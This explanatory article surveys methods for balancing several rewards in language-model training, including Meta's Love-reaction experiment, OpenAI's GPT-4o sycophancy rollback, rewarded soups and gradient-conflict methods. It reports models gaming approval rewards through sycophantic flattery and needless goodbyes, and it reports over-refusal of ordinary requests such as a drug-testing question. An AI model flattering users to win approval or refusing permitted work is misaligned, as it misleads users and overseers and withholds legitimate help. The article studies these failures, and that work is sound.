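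Before they trained a policy, the researchers knew that the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped. They left the data mostly unchanged and relied on the safety reward to correct the bias against refusals.

### Mixture of Judges

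The experiment builds on Mixture of Judges, an earlier training framework from Meta. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues designed it because they objected to using the same weighted sum of rewards for every prompt (*The Perfect Blend*, 2024). They point out that a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary questions but can lead to risky answers to dangerous ones.

The framework sorts prompts into tasks that don't overlap, each with one reward model. Developers either assign the tasks when they collect the prompts or ask a language model to classify them. "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" goes to the helpfulness model and "How to make a bomb?" goes to the safety model. This is a simple form of routing, since the prompt's category determines which reward model is used.

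Each task can also have constraints, which are judges that pass or fail a response. Some judges are programs that compare a maths answer with the known one, run code against tests, or check that a response has the two paragraphs the user asked for. Others are language models that look for needless refusals, factual errors or unsafe content. The judges make up for known weaknesses in the reward models. For example, when Meta's reward model scored two attempts to simplify 9 × 12/7 × (−35/36), it gave 4.75 to the one that reached 15 and 4.59 to the one that reached the correct answer, −15. A maths judge rejects the first attempt whatever its score.

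Xu and colleagues offer several ways to train the policy. The one Meta later used for Love reactions has four steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The framework discards any response that fails a judge, or whose probability has risen too far above its level in the starting model.
3. The task's reward model picks the highest-scoring response that remains.
4. Training makes this response more likely, in proportion to σ(r − r_baseline), the estimated chance that it beats a baseline answer.

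The framework then combines the updates from all the tasks:

new model weights = old model weights + α × (ρ1 g1 + ρ2 g2 + …).

Here g is the update from one task, ρ is the weight the developer gives that task, and α is the step size. Xu and colleagues present separating the tasks as a way to avoid compromises between conflicting goals. But as in SafeSearch, every task trains the same policy, so the developer still has to choose the weights.

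Xu and colleagues tested the framework on Llama 3 70B with five tasks, one of which already rewarded user approval, using a predictor trained on a million reactions to a chatbot on social media. For comparison, they trained a policy with PPO on a single reward model for all the tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, that policy's score fell to 0.6%, while the best version of the new framework reached 76%. The PPO policy could still program, since it scored 66% when the prompt included four worked examples, but it had learned to write something else when the prompt had none.

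The researchers then removed the judges but kept the separate tasks. After about 180 training steps, performance on coding problems without worked examples fell much as it had with PPO. The separate tasks were therefore not enough to prevent the collapse without the judges.

### Three weights for Love

Han and colleagues gave each of their three reward models its own set of prompts.

| Reward model | What it learned from | Prompts on which it scores replies |
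|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Pairs compared by annotators | Instructions and reasoning questions from annotators and users |
| Safety | Pairs that annotators checked for safety violations | Adversarial prompts |
| Love | Hearts from users | Messages from users |

Meta's researchers describe no judge for the Love task and call their way of combining the rewards linear mixing. The helpfulness weight was always 0.7 and the safety weight 0.3. The Love weight was 0 for the baseline policy, 0.1 for a moderate one and 0.3 for an aggressive one. The three policies were otherwise trained the same way. At each step, the policy wrote four responses to a prompt and learned from the best one. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three policies, and each policy answered at least a million prompts.

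| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the Love model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

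Hearts are so rare that the gains are based on small counts. Per million prompts, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate policy 1,097 and the aggressive policy 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate policy's gain is 7 to 187 extra hearts. This interval treats every prompt as independent, but one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The moderate policy's 9.7% gain could therefore be close to zero, while the aggressive policy's 28% gain is much more certain.

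Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate policy and 16% for the aggressive one. The scores have no fixed zero, so the differences between them are more informative than these percentages. If the scores are on their original scale, a response that scores 0.07 points lower should lose about 52% of comparisons, and one that scores 0.25 points lower should lose about 56%. The aggressive policy was noticeably less helpful by the annotators' standard, but a reader who saw one reply from each policy would often have preferred the aggressive policy's reply.

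The new replies were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they were not longer than before. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both policies trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive policy sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data.

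The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28%. If replies with "bye" still received hearts at double the rate, an extra 2% of such replies would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone. The cause affects how one judges the result, because almost anyone, including the user who receives it, would consider a needless goodbye an error. Whether a warmer reply that asks fewer questions is better depends on one's values, and the people who left the hearts disagree on this with the annotators who wrote the preference data.

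### A correction on the wrong prompts

The safety reward was meant to offset the Love model's bias against refusals, but the separation of prompts made this difficult. When the policy refused a request in an ordinary user's message, the Love model could give the refusal a low score, and the safety model never scored it. The safety model could reward refusals only on the adversarial prompts, in the hope that the behavior would generalize to ordinary messages.

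Unsafe responses rose from 11.4% to about 12.8%, so the correction seems to have been incomplete. But they rose as much with a Love weight of 0.1 as with 0.3, and one would expect a larger rise at the larger weight if the bias were the only cause.

To address the goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest replacing the linear mix with a constraint. The policy would earn the Love reward only for replies that also scored above a helpfulness threshold. A farewell to someone who is leaving would qualify, but not one in answer to "hello".

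The proposal would use helpfulness as a judge on the Love task, which is how Mixture of Judges was meant to work. *GDPO* (2026) offers some support from another field, reporting that models trained to balance accuracy against efficiency behaved more predictably with a conditioned reward. But Meta would have had to choose the threshold and, because the scores have no fixed zero point, apply it to the difference between a reply's score and a baseline answer's. A helpfulness constraint also would not protect valid refusals, which would need a safety judge on the same prompts.

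In the meantime, Han and colleagues recommend sweeping the weights, which means training a policy at each of several settings and comparing the results. Each policy took 256 high-end processors one to two days to train, so a sweep can cover only a few settings. None of their three policies beats another on both helpfulness and Love reactions, so the developer has to choose among them. Han and colleagues judged the moderate policy a healthy balance.

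### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o reached all users on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal ...". It also says that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

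OpenAI called its account an early assessment and blamed ChatGPT's sycophancy on the combination of changes, whereas the common version of the story blames the thumbs-up reward. It also thought memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI did not name the primary reward signal, give any weights, or describe a version trained without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the new reward caused.

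The update passed most of its checks:

- OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

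OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable numbers, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were a weak check on this reward because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal the reward had trained the model to improve. A good result was likely whether the model had become more useful or only more agreeable. Meta's experiment had the same limitation, since it used hearts as both the reward and the measure of success. Researchers noticed the goodbyes by reading replies.

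OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and release some updates to volunteers first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

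### Why a fixed weight does not fix a reward's influence

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are about to quit their job with no other work lined up. In reply A, the chatbot asks how they will pay the rent. In reply B, it congratulates them on their courage. The existing reward has a weight of 0.7 and scores A 1 point higher than B. A new approval reward scores B 3 points higher than A.

| Weight of the approval reward | Calculation | Result |
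|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 × 1 | A leads by 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 | A leads by 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 | B leads by 0.2 |

At first, any lead in the existing reward is enough for A to win. By the last row, A needs a lead of about 1.3 points. The existing reward's weight stays at 0.7 throughout, so a developer who checked only that weight would miss the change.

OpenAI's description of reward signals with relative weights suggests roughly this kind of sum. In Meta's experiment, by contrast, no reply received two scores, so the rewards competed through the updates to the policy. Han and colleagues attribute the losses to a constant optimisation budget, in which optimising for Love leaves less for helpfulness and safety. If training can change the policy only by a limited amount, only each reward's share of the total weight matters. The weights add up to 1.0 for the baseline,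 1.1 for the moderate policy and 1.3 for the aggressive one. Helpfulness therefore falls from 70% of the total to 64% and then 54%, and safety from 30% to 27% and then 23%, although their weights stay the same.

Even the shares can mislead, because they don't account for each reward's units. Between the baseline and the aggressive policy, the average Love score rose by 0.0072 while helpfulness fell by 0.25. In a sum weighted by the shares, the gain would count for 0.3 × 0.0072, or about 0.002, and the loss for 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175, so the Love reward would hardly matter. It mattered in Meta's system because the Love model chose the best of four replies to each of its own prompts, and that choice depends on the order of the scores, however close they are.

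Helpfulness's smaller share of the training isn't the only possible cause of its drop. The Love reward also taught habits that a helpfulness model is likely to score low, such as ending conversations early, and an update for one reward can directly undo part of an update for another. Some newer methods correct such conflicts within the training update. To separate the two causes, Meta would have needed another policy that spent the same share of its training on something that doesn't conflict with helpfulness. Either way, adding a reward changes the trade-off among all the existing ones, so developers need to test them all again.

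### User approval since the rollback

Meta's later work on social chatbots relies less on user reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several reactions, including hearts and thumbs-up, but concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

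They found that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and they connect this with sycophancy in ChatGPT. Users also tend to skip the button when the model asks a clarifying question and press it for the final answer, so a model trained on this feedback favours long answers over questions. Approval rates also differ between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the use without judging the reply.

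Nie and colleagues therefore use predicted reactions only as additional scores when they rank candidate replies for fine-tuning, and they rebuild this dataset once for each new version. In the Love experiment, by contrast, the policy repeatedly wrote replies and learned from the best-scoring ones over about 10,000 steps, so a habit like saying goodbye could become more and more common.

The team limits the result of training as well as the reward weights. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. This limit responds to a reward's actual influence on the policy, which its nominal weight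 doesn't reveal. But engagement is still the goal of the product, and the main reward model learns from annotators who rank replies by how engaging they are.

For GPT-5, OpenAI took a different approach and added another reward by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

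These are large improvements, and this time OpenAI measured the problem directly. But the offline figure comes from the same kind of score that the training rewarded, so it is open to the same doubt as Meta's count of hearts. User approval still affects which answers people get. GPT-5 in ChatGPT has a router that sends each question to either a faster model or one that reasons for longer, and OpenAI trains the router partly on how often users prefer each model's responses.

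## Rewarded soups: one model per reward, mixed afterwards

Meta had to train a new policy for each weight it tried for the Love reward. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to explore such trade-offs with much less computation. Developers train one model for each reward, then average the finished models in whatever proportions they like. The method is named after "model soups", an earlier technique that averages models trained with different settings.

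Developers set the proportions after training, so they could let users choose them. Some newer systems instead use a small network to help set the proportions, which then change from one prompt, or even one word, to the next.

### Training first, choosing later

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The method has five steps:

1. Start with one model that already follows instructions, and make a copy of it for each reward.
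2. Train each copy by reinforcement learning on its own reward alone. Two rewards give two specialists, with parameters θ1 and θ2.
3. Average the specialists' parameters: θ = λ1θ1 + λ2θ2 + … , where the coefficients λ are zero or more and add up to 1.
4. Try many settings of λ on held-back prompts and keep the one that scores best on the user's own reward.
5. Answer questions with the averaged model, which is no larger or slower than one specialist.

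If a parameter is 0.20 in a model trained for helpfulness and 0.30 in one trained for safety, averaging the two models with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.23 for that parameter.

The usual alternative is multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). The developer trains a model on a weighted sum of the rewards, so every new weighting needs a new model. With three rewards and weights in steps of 0.2, there are 21 weightings. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) reports that training 21 such models for one chatbot task took 509 GPU-hours, compared with 77 for three specialists.

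### Two working hypotheses

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so it isn't obvious that averaging parameters should work. Rame and colleagues state two hypotheses that the method depends on.

The first is linear mode connectivity. For every reward R_k and every choice of λ,

R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i).

The averaged model's score on each reward is at least the average of the specialists' scores, weighted the same way as the models. If two specialists score 80 and 20 for safety, an even mix must score at least 50.

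The other is Pareto optimality. The set of averaged models, {Σ λ_i θ_i}, should contain a model for every point on the Pareto front. If it does, for every user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, some λ gives the best model this kind of training can produce.

Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses approximately hold in a simplified case, where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters with a single peak and the rewards' curvatures line up along the same directions. This is a reasonable approximation when the specialists stay close to each other, which is why the specialists need to start from the same pre-trained model. Linear mode connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch.

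For real language models, the evidence for both hypotheses is experimental. Pareto optimality is harder to test because nobody knows the true Pareto front, so Rame and colleagues could only check whether averaging did as well as MORL with the same data and training settings.

### Summaries from LLaMA-7b

Their main language experiments used LLaMA-7b, an early open model from Meta, to write one-sentence summaries. One reward model scored each summary's completeness and another scored its faithfulness to the source. The researchers trained one specialist on each reward, then moved λ from 0 (all completeness) to 1 (all faithfulness) and plotted both scores.

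They compared the resulting front with MORL's by hypervolume, which they measured as the area between a front and an ideal point, so a smaller value is better.

| Texts | Rewarded soups | MORL |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Averaging was about 8% worse than MORL on news and less than 1% better on Reddit posts, a lead too small to matter much. But averaging needed only two training runs. Both fronts lay above the straight line between the specialists, as linear mode connectivity predicts.

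The summaries change less smoothly than the scores. For an article about vigilante mobs in Malawi who hunted supposed vampires, the summary at λ = 0 includes the killings and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy. At λ = 1 the summary is only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." In the summary at λ = 0.7, the mobs arrest suspected vampires, while at λ = 0.9 the authorities arrest suspected mob members. At least one of these looks like a mistake, even though faithfulness had most of the weight in both summaries.

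Rame and colleagues also averaged four specialist models for a chatbot. All four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in their architecture and training. Their disagreements therefore came mostly from errors, and the good result is only weak evidence that averaging works when rewards apply different standards.

### Strongly opposed rewards

Averaging did better against MORL when the rewards were more similar. In a captioning experiment, MORL won when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a measure of overlap with human captions, because training on METEOR lowered the other scores. In image generation, averaging got worse when the researchers added a reward that detected unsuitable images and conflicted with image quality. They concede that averaging will probably do less well when rewards are fully opposed. They also tried to correct conflicts inside the training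 update, without success.

Their proof gives one reason. Take every direction in which the parameters can move, compare how sharply the two rewards curve along it, and let M be the largest ratio. Suppose the two specialists trade equal gains and losses, each beating the other by Δ on its own reward. For a user who values the rewards equally, the best average then falls short of the best possible model by at most

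Δ × (M − 1)² / (4(M − 1)² + 16M).

The loss is zero if M is 1, at most 2.8% of Δ if M is 2, and up to 16.7% if M is 10. Opposed rewards also move the specialists further apart, in which case the quadratic approximation may fail altogether.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²,
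r2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The specialists are at the two peaks, (1, 1) and (3, −1). The table compares four ways to serve a user who values the rewards equally.

| Model | Position | Average of r1 and r2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the average of the rewards | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |
| Even mix of the specialists | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Best mix of the specialists (29% and 71%) | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
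| Even mix of two models trained on blended rewards | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |

The even mix loses 0.90 compared with the best model. Most of this loss comes from assuming that equal priorities call for equal coefficients. The second reward falls off four times as steeply along y, so the best mix for this user is 71% the second specialist. No λ can recover the other 0.26, because the best model does not lie on the line between the specialists.

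The last row shows the remedy that Xie and colleagues propose. They train one model on 40% of r1 and 60% of r2, and another on the reverse, then average the two models. In general, each model gives its main reward a share β of more than half and splits the rest equally among the others. This takes no more full training runs than ordinary rewarded soups, apart from short trials to choose β. But the developer must put the rewards on a common scale before training, and must retrain the models to include a new reward in every blend, whereas ordinary rewarded soups need only one new specialist.

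### Who sets the coefficients

Rame and colleagues argue that choosing λ after training is more transparent. When developers fix the trade-off beforehand, engineers have to guess what users will want, and responsibility shifts from the people affected to the engineers. The model then reflects the expectations of a small group of annotators, often with little documentation. If λ is chosen afterwards, a user or several parties in conflict could compare a range of finished models and choose one. If their preferences changed, they could change λ without retraining.

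A soup's coefficients are a short list of numbers, so anyone who has the specialist models can try different numbers and compare the answers. A critic of Llama 2's threshold would have had to retrain the model to see the effect of another value.

But someone still has to set λ. In Rame and colleagues' method, the developer samples many settings and keeps the one with the highest "user's reward" on validation prompts. Somebody has to write or train that reward and pick those prompts. Suppose the reward was trained on labels from people who preferred the guarded answer to the question about painkillers. That reward would favour a λ with more of the safety specialist. A user might then see a coefficient of 0.8 for safety, but not the labels that led to it. Letting users set λ directly avoids this problem, but the company still decides whether they can.

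λ can also only choose among the rewards on offer. If the same annotators supplied the labels for every reward model, no mixture of the specialists will represent people whose views the labels left out. Rame and colleagues themselves want personalisation to have limits, perhaps set by models trained on carefully inspected rewards. This leaves a good deal of the decision with the developer.

Another problem is that the same λ applies to every prompt. The Mixture of Judges paper makes a similar criticism of fixed reward weights. Kong and colleagues estimated how much this lowers scores by trying many mixtures on each prompt and keeping the best for a given set of priorities. Compared with setting λ equal to the user's priorities, this raised the weighted score by 1.5% to 13.1% on Beaver, a set of user questions that includes dangerous ones, and by up to 24.7% on summaries. These gains are upper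 limits because the researchers chose each mixture after seeing the scores, but they explain why researchers wanted a network that could set λ for each prompt.

### HoE: routers over adapters

*Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes HoE, a three-part system that combines user-chosen priorities with learned routers.

The bottom layer is a set of adapters. Li and colleagues subtract the starting model's parameters from each specialist's and compress the difference into an adapter that keeps the largest changes. They also make adapters for blends, such as equal parts helpfulness and harmlessness, by merging the specialists' changes. Merging strengthens changes that help every objective and suppresses conflicting ones. None of this needs training if suitable specialists already exist.

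The middle layer is a set of small routers inside the language model that score each adapter based on the model's internal state. Li and colleagues train each router for one set of priorities, for example 25% helpfulness, 25% harmlessness and 50% humour, while the adapters stay fixed. The training puts most weight on whichever reward is furthest below its target, after allowing for the priorities. A plain weighted sum tended to push the model to one extreme or make training collapse.

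The top layer selects the adapters and routers whose priorities are closest to the user's. If a user asks for 60% of one quality and 40% of another, and HoE has experts for 50/50 and 70/30, each expert gets half the weight. The selected routers then set how much each adapter contributes at each point in the answer.

Li and colleagues show this with a user who asks what to say to a friend whose heavy makeup makes her look like a clown. The user gives helpfulness, harmlessness and humour roughly equal priority. The helpfulness adapter has the most influence while the model writes "Maybe you could say something like". The harmlessness and humour adapters gain influence as the model suggests telling the friend that she looks beautiful without makeup.

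The experiments compared HoE with 15 other methods. On HelpSteer, which rates five qualities of a response, HoE averaged 62.1 when all five had equal weight. Rewarded soups averaged 58.2. MOD, which mixes the specialists' predictions of the next word, averaged 60.0, and RiC, which puts the desired scores in the prompt, averaged 61.1. HoE took 1.23 times as long as a single model to answer, while MOD took about three times as long. Training a router took about 3 hours on four processors, compared with 42 hours for a specialist.

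HoE did less well when it had to combine helpfulness with harmlessness. Li and colleagues tested it on two datasets that none of the methods had trained on, and it came first in 11 of 14 comparisons. All three losses were on mixtures that included both qualities. On HelpSteer2, HoE scored 0.66 for the pair, barely above the unmodified model's 0.63, while rewarded soups scored 0.74 and the best methods 0.95. Adding two more routers raised HoE only to 0.69. On the other dataset, however, HoE beat rewarded soups on this pair by 1.02 to 0.88. In another test, Li and colleagues found RiC slightly ahead of HoE at some helpful–harmless weightings, and they suggest that RiC's further training on new responses helps it handle strong conflicts.

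### Evolutionary Soups: a gate at every layer

Kong and colleagues published Evolutionary Soups in August 2026. They train a specialist for each reward in the form of an adapter, freeze the adapters, and add a small gate. At each of the language model's layers, the gate reads the internal state h and sets one coefficient per adapter:

layer output = shared layer(h) + Σ λ_i(h) × adapter_i(h).

The coefficients add up to 1, and any of them can be exactly 0 or 1, so the gate can use a single adapter or ignore one completely. They can differ between layers and between tokens (the words or parts of words that the model processes).

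The researchers use an evolutionary search to find good gates. They start with 20 random gates for two rewards, or 40 for three. In each generation, they combine pairs of gates, make random changes, and score parents and offspring on 1,024 fresh prompts. They keep the gates that together cover the widest range of good trade-offs. The gates never receive the user's priorities. When a user states them, the system picks from the final set the gate with the best recorded score for those priorities.

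When asked how to hack an entire computer network, the model began to explain an attack if it used the gate that scored highest for helpfulness on this prompt. With a balanced gate, it refused and suggested ways to learn about network security, and with the safest gate, it refused in one line. But with the gate that had the highest safety score, the model also refused to say what it knew about drug testing. Kong and colleagues warn that anyone with the adapters and gates could easily switch to a less safe model.

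The experiments tested all the methods on Llama 2 7B with two or three rewards per task. The table gives the total training cost for the three tasks and the average weighted score over 11 or 21 sets of priorities, with each reward scaled from 0 to 1.

| Method | Beaver | Summary | Assistant | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.701 | 152 |
| MOD | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.700 | 152 |
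| RiC | 0.491 | 0.585 | 0.671 | 45 |
| HoE | 0.743 | 0.640 | 0.690 | 292 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 502 |
| A new model for each set of priorities | 0.709 | 0.659 | 0.746 | 944 |

Evolutionary Soups beat rewarded soups by 3% to 10%. HoE had a lower weighted average reward than rewarded soups on all three tasks, although Li and colleagues had found it better at every weighting in their two-reward tests. The new comparison ran HoE only once, and a weighted average doesn't measure the worst reward, which HoE's routers aim to raise. But when Kong and colleagues compared the methods by worst reward, HoE was only slightly ahead of rewarded soups on Beaver and behind on the other two tasks. These results cast doubt on whether HoE's routers improve on plain averaging.

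The comparison also favours Evolutionary Soups because it could use its best gate for each user, while rewarded soups had to use the model obtained directly from the user's priorities, without the search over λ that Rame and colleagues recommend. On Beaver, for a user who weights helpfulness at 30% and safety at 70%, rewarded soups scored 0.651 and Evolutionary Soups 0.691. The safety specialist scored 0.960 for safety, so it would have scored at least 0.7 × 0.960 = 0.672 for this user, even with a helpfulness score of zero. A search over λ could have found that model and closed at least half the gap.

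Separate coefficients for each layer also help some language models more than others. When Kong and colleagues used one set of coefficients for all layers, the Beaver score fell from 0.776 to 0.750 on Llama 2 but only from 0.806 to 0.804 on Qwen2.

### What a stated preference means to a gate

With rewarded soups, a user can see how the model weighs helpfulness against safety by reading two coefficients. Evolutionary Soups uses a separate set of coefficients for each layer and token, so a 100-token answer from Llama 2, which has 32 layers, involves 3,200 sets. A developer can record them all, but there are too many for a person to check one by one. Li and colleagues' diagram explaining HoE's answer about makeup covers only one component in the last layer.

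The coefficients are also harder to explain. If a gate gave more weight to the safety adapter on the painkiller question, it would be because similar choices had scored well with the reward models during evolution. Nobody would have written a rule for medication, and the user's stated priorities would have affected the coefficients only through the choice of gate.

Kong and colleagues' results suggest that even this choice can ignore much of what the user asked for. On Beaver, Evolutionary Soups scores 0.960, 0.870, 0.780 and 0.691 for users who put 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the weight on safety. The score drops by about 0.09 each time, as it would if all four users had received the same gate, one that scores 0.96 for safety and only 0.06 for helpfulness. A user who asked for 30% helpfulness therefore seems to have got the same model as one who asked for none. The same pattern appears at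 the other end of the scale, so eight of the eleven sets of priorities appear to have shared just two gates.

The weighted sum causes this, because it gives the lopsided gate 0.69 for this user, while a model that scored 0.61 on both rewards would get only 0.61. Kong and colleagues also report results for a different rule, which multiplies each reward's distance from the best possible score by the user's weight for that reward, then picks the gate whose largest result is smallest. For the same user, the lopsided gate gets 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 and the gate they selected gets 0.18. To get 0.18, the selected gate must have scored at least 0.41 for helpfulness and 0.74 for safety. The user's stated priorities are the same under both rules, but helpfulness is 0.06 with the weighted sum and at least 0.41 with the second rule, and the developer chooses which rule to use.

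## RACO, GD²PO and ORPG: conflict settled inside the training update

Rewarded soups trains a separate specialist for each reward and leaves the trade-off until afterwards. Three methods from 2026 instead train one model on all the objectives and deal with conflicts at every training step, when two objectives would change the same parameters in different ways. RACO adds a correction to a weighted update, GD²PO discards responses on which the rewards conflict, and ORPG can protect one objective from the other.

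### When two gradients conflict

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how fast an objective rises as each parameter increases. Together the numbers point in the direction in which the objective rises fastest, and training moves the parameters a small step that way. (If the objective is a loss, training moves the opposite way.)

The dot product of a step and an objective's gradient is found by multiplying the two parameter by parameter and adding up the results. A small step raises the objective if this sum is positive and lowers it if the sum is negative. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because following either one then makes the other objective worse. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) applies this test in a method called PCGrad.

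Suppose a model has two parameters. The gradient for helpfulness is g1 = (1, 0) and the gradient for safety is g2 = (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, so they conflict. Adding them gives (0.5, 1), so the safety gradient cancels half of the helpfulness gradient on the first parameter. If the safety gradient were (−1, 0), the sum would be zero and the model would learn nothing from either objective. A weighted sum of rewards has the same problem, since its gradient is the weighted sum of the separate gradients. A zero sum could mean that both gradients are zero, or that they are large and cancel out.

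PCGrad's remedy is projection, which removes from one gradient the part that points against the other:

projected g2 = g2 − (g1·g2 / ‖g1‖²) × g1.

In this example, projecting g2 turns it into (0, 1), and adding g1 gives (1, 1). Projecting g1 instead turns it into (0.8, 0.4), and adding g2 gives (0.3, 1.4). PCGrad projects both gradients and adds the results. The gains in the table are dot products, so they measure how fast each objective rises at the start of the step.

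| Update | Result | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in safety | Equivalent sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | g1 + g2 |
| Protect helpfulness | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.5 g1 + g2 |
| Protect safety | (0.3, 1.4) | 0.30 | 1.25 | g1 + 1.4 g2 |
| Project both | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.5 g1 + 1.4 g2 |

Each protected objective gains as much as it would without the other. The geometry doesn't determine which objective to protect, so whoever chooses is deciding whether helpfulness or safety takes priority.

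The last column shows that every projection amounts to a weighted sum with different weights. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves this for PCGrad in general. Projecting both gradients leaves the weights almost equal, at 1.5 and 1.4, and mostly makes the step longer. If we shorten the step to the plain sum's length, the gains are 0.55 and 0.69, close to the plain sum's 0.50 and 0.75.

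These weights change at every step, and researchers dispute whether that leads to results that fixed weights can't reach. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that on a range of language and vision tasks, a plain weighted sum with well-chosen weights did as well as the specialised methods. But finding those weights took a great deal of computation, and *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) considers such a search infeasible when there are many tasks. A method that adjusts the weights as it goes could save a developer a sweep like Meta's, but it could also end up at a trade-off that nobody chose.

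### RACO: a correction limited by the user's weights

In February 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, proposed RACO, which needs no reward models. Each objective has its own preference labels and its own DPO loss, and the user gives each objective a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of each loss, and their weighted sum g0.
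2. Choose a share p for each gradient in a correction that favours whichever objective would otherwise improve least.
3. Cut any share that exceeds the user's weight for that objective, so that it becomes min(p, w).
4. Mix the gradients in these shares, rescale the mixture to c times the length of g0, add it to g0, and move the parameters so as to lower the losses.

Without the third part, this is essentially CAGrad, from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021). Chen and colleagues added the limit because CAGrad can overcorrect. They show this with a toy model with two prompts and two objectives that always prefer opposite responses. The user weights one objective at 5% and the other at 95%. At the first step, CAGrad gives the 5% objective 69% of the correction, and RACO's limit reduces this to 14%.

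| After 100 steps | Loss on the 5% objective | Loss on the 95% objective | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain weighted loss | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO converges, it does so at a point where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, which is also where training on the plain weighted loss stops. The toy model has only one such point, with losses of about 3.00 and 0.05, so both methods are heading for the same trade-off. After 100 steps, plain training has nearly reached it, while RACO is still at a point where the loss on the 5% objective is lower.

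In theory, RACO doesn't change the chosen trade-off. But developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and the correction can affect where the model is by then. A real language model also has many points where the gradient is zero, and the theorem doesn't determine which one RACO will reach. The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas developers estimate them from small batches in real training.

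A user can read the priority between objectives in w. The result also depends on the constant c, which sets the size of the correction. Chen and colleagues chose c by trial for each model family, from 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to 0.8 for the base models. In one test, a larger c slightly improved summary quality but made the summaries wordier.

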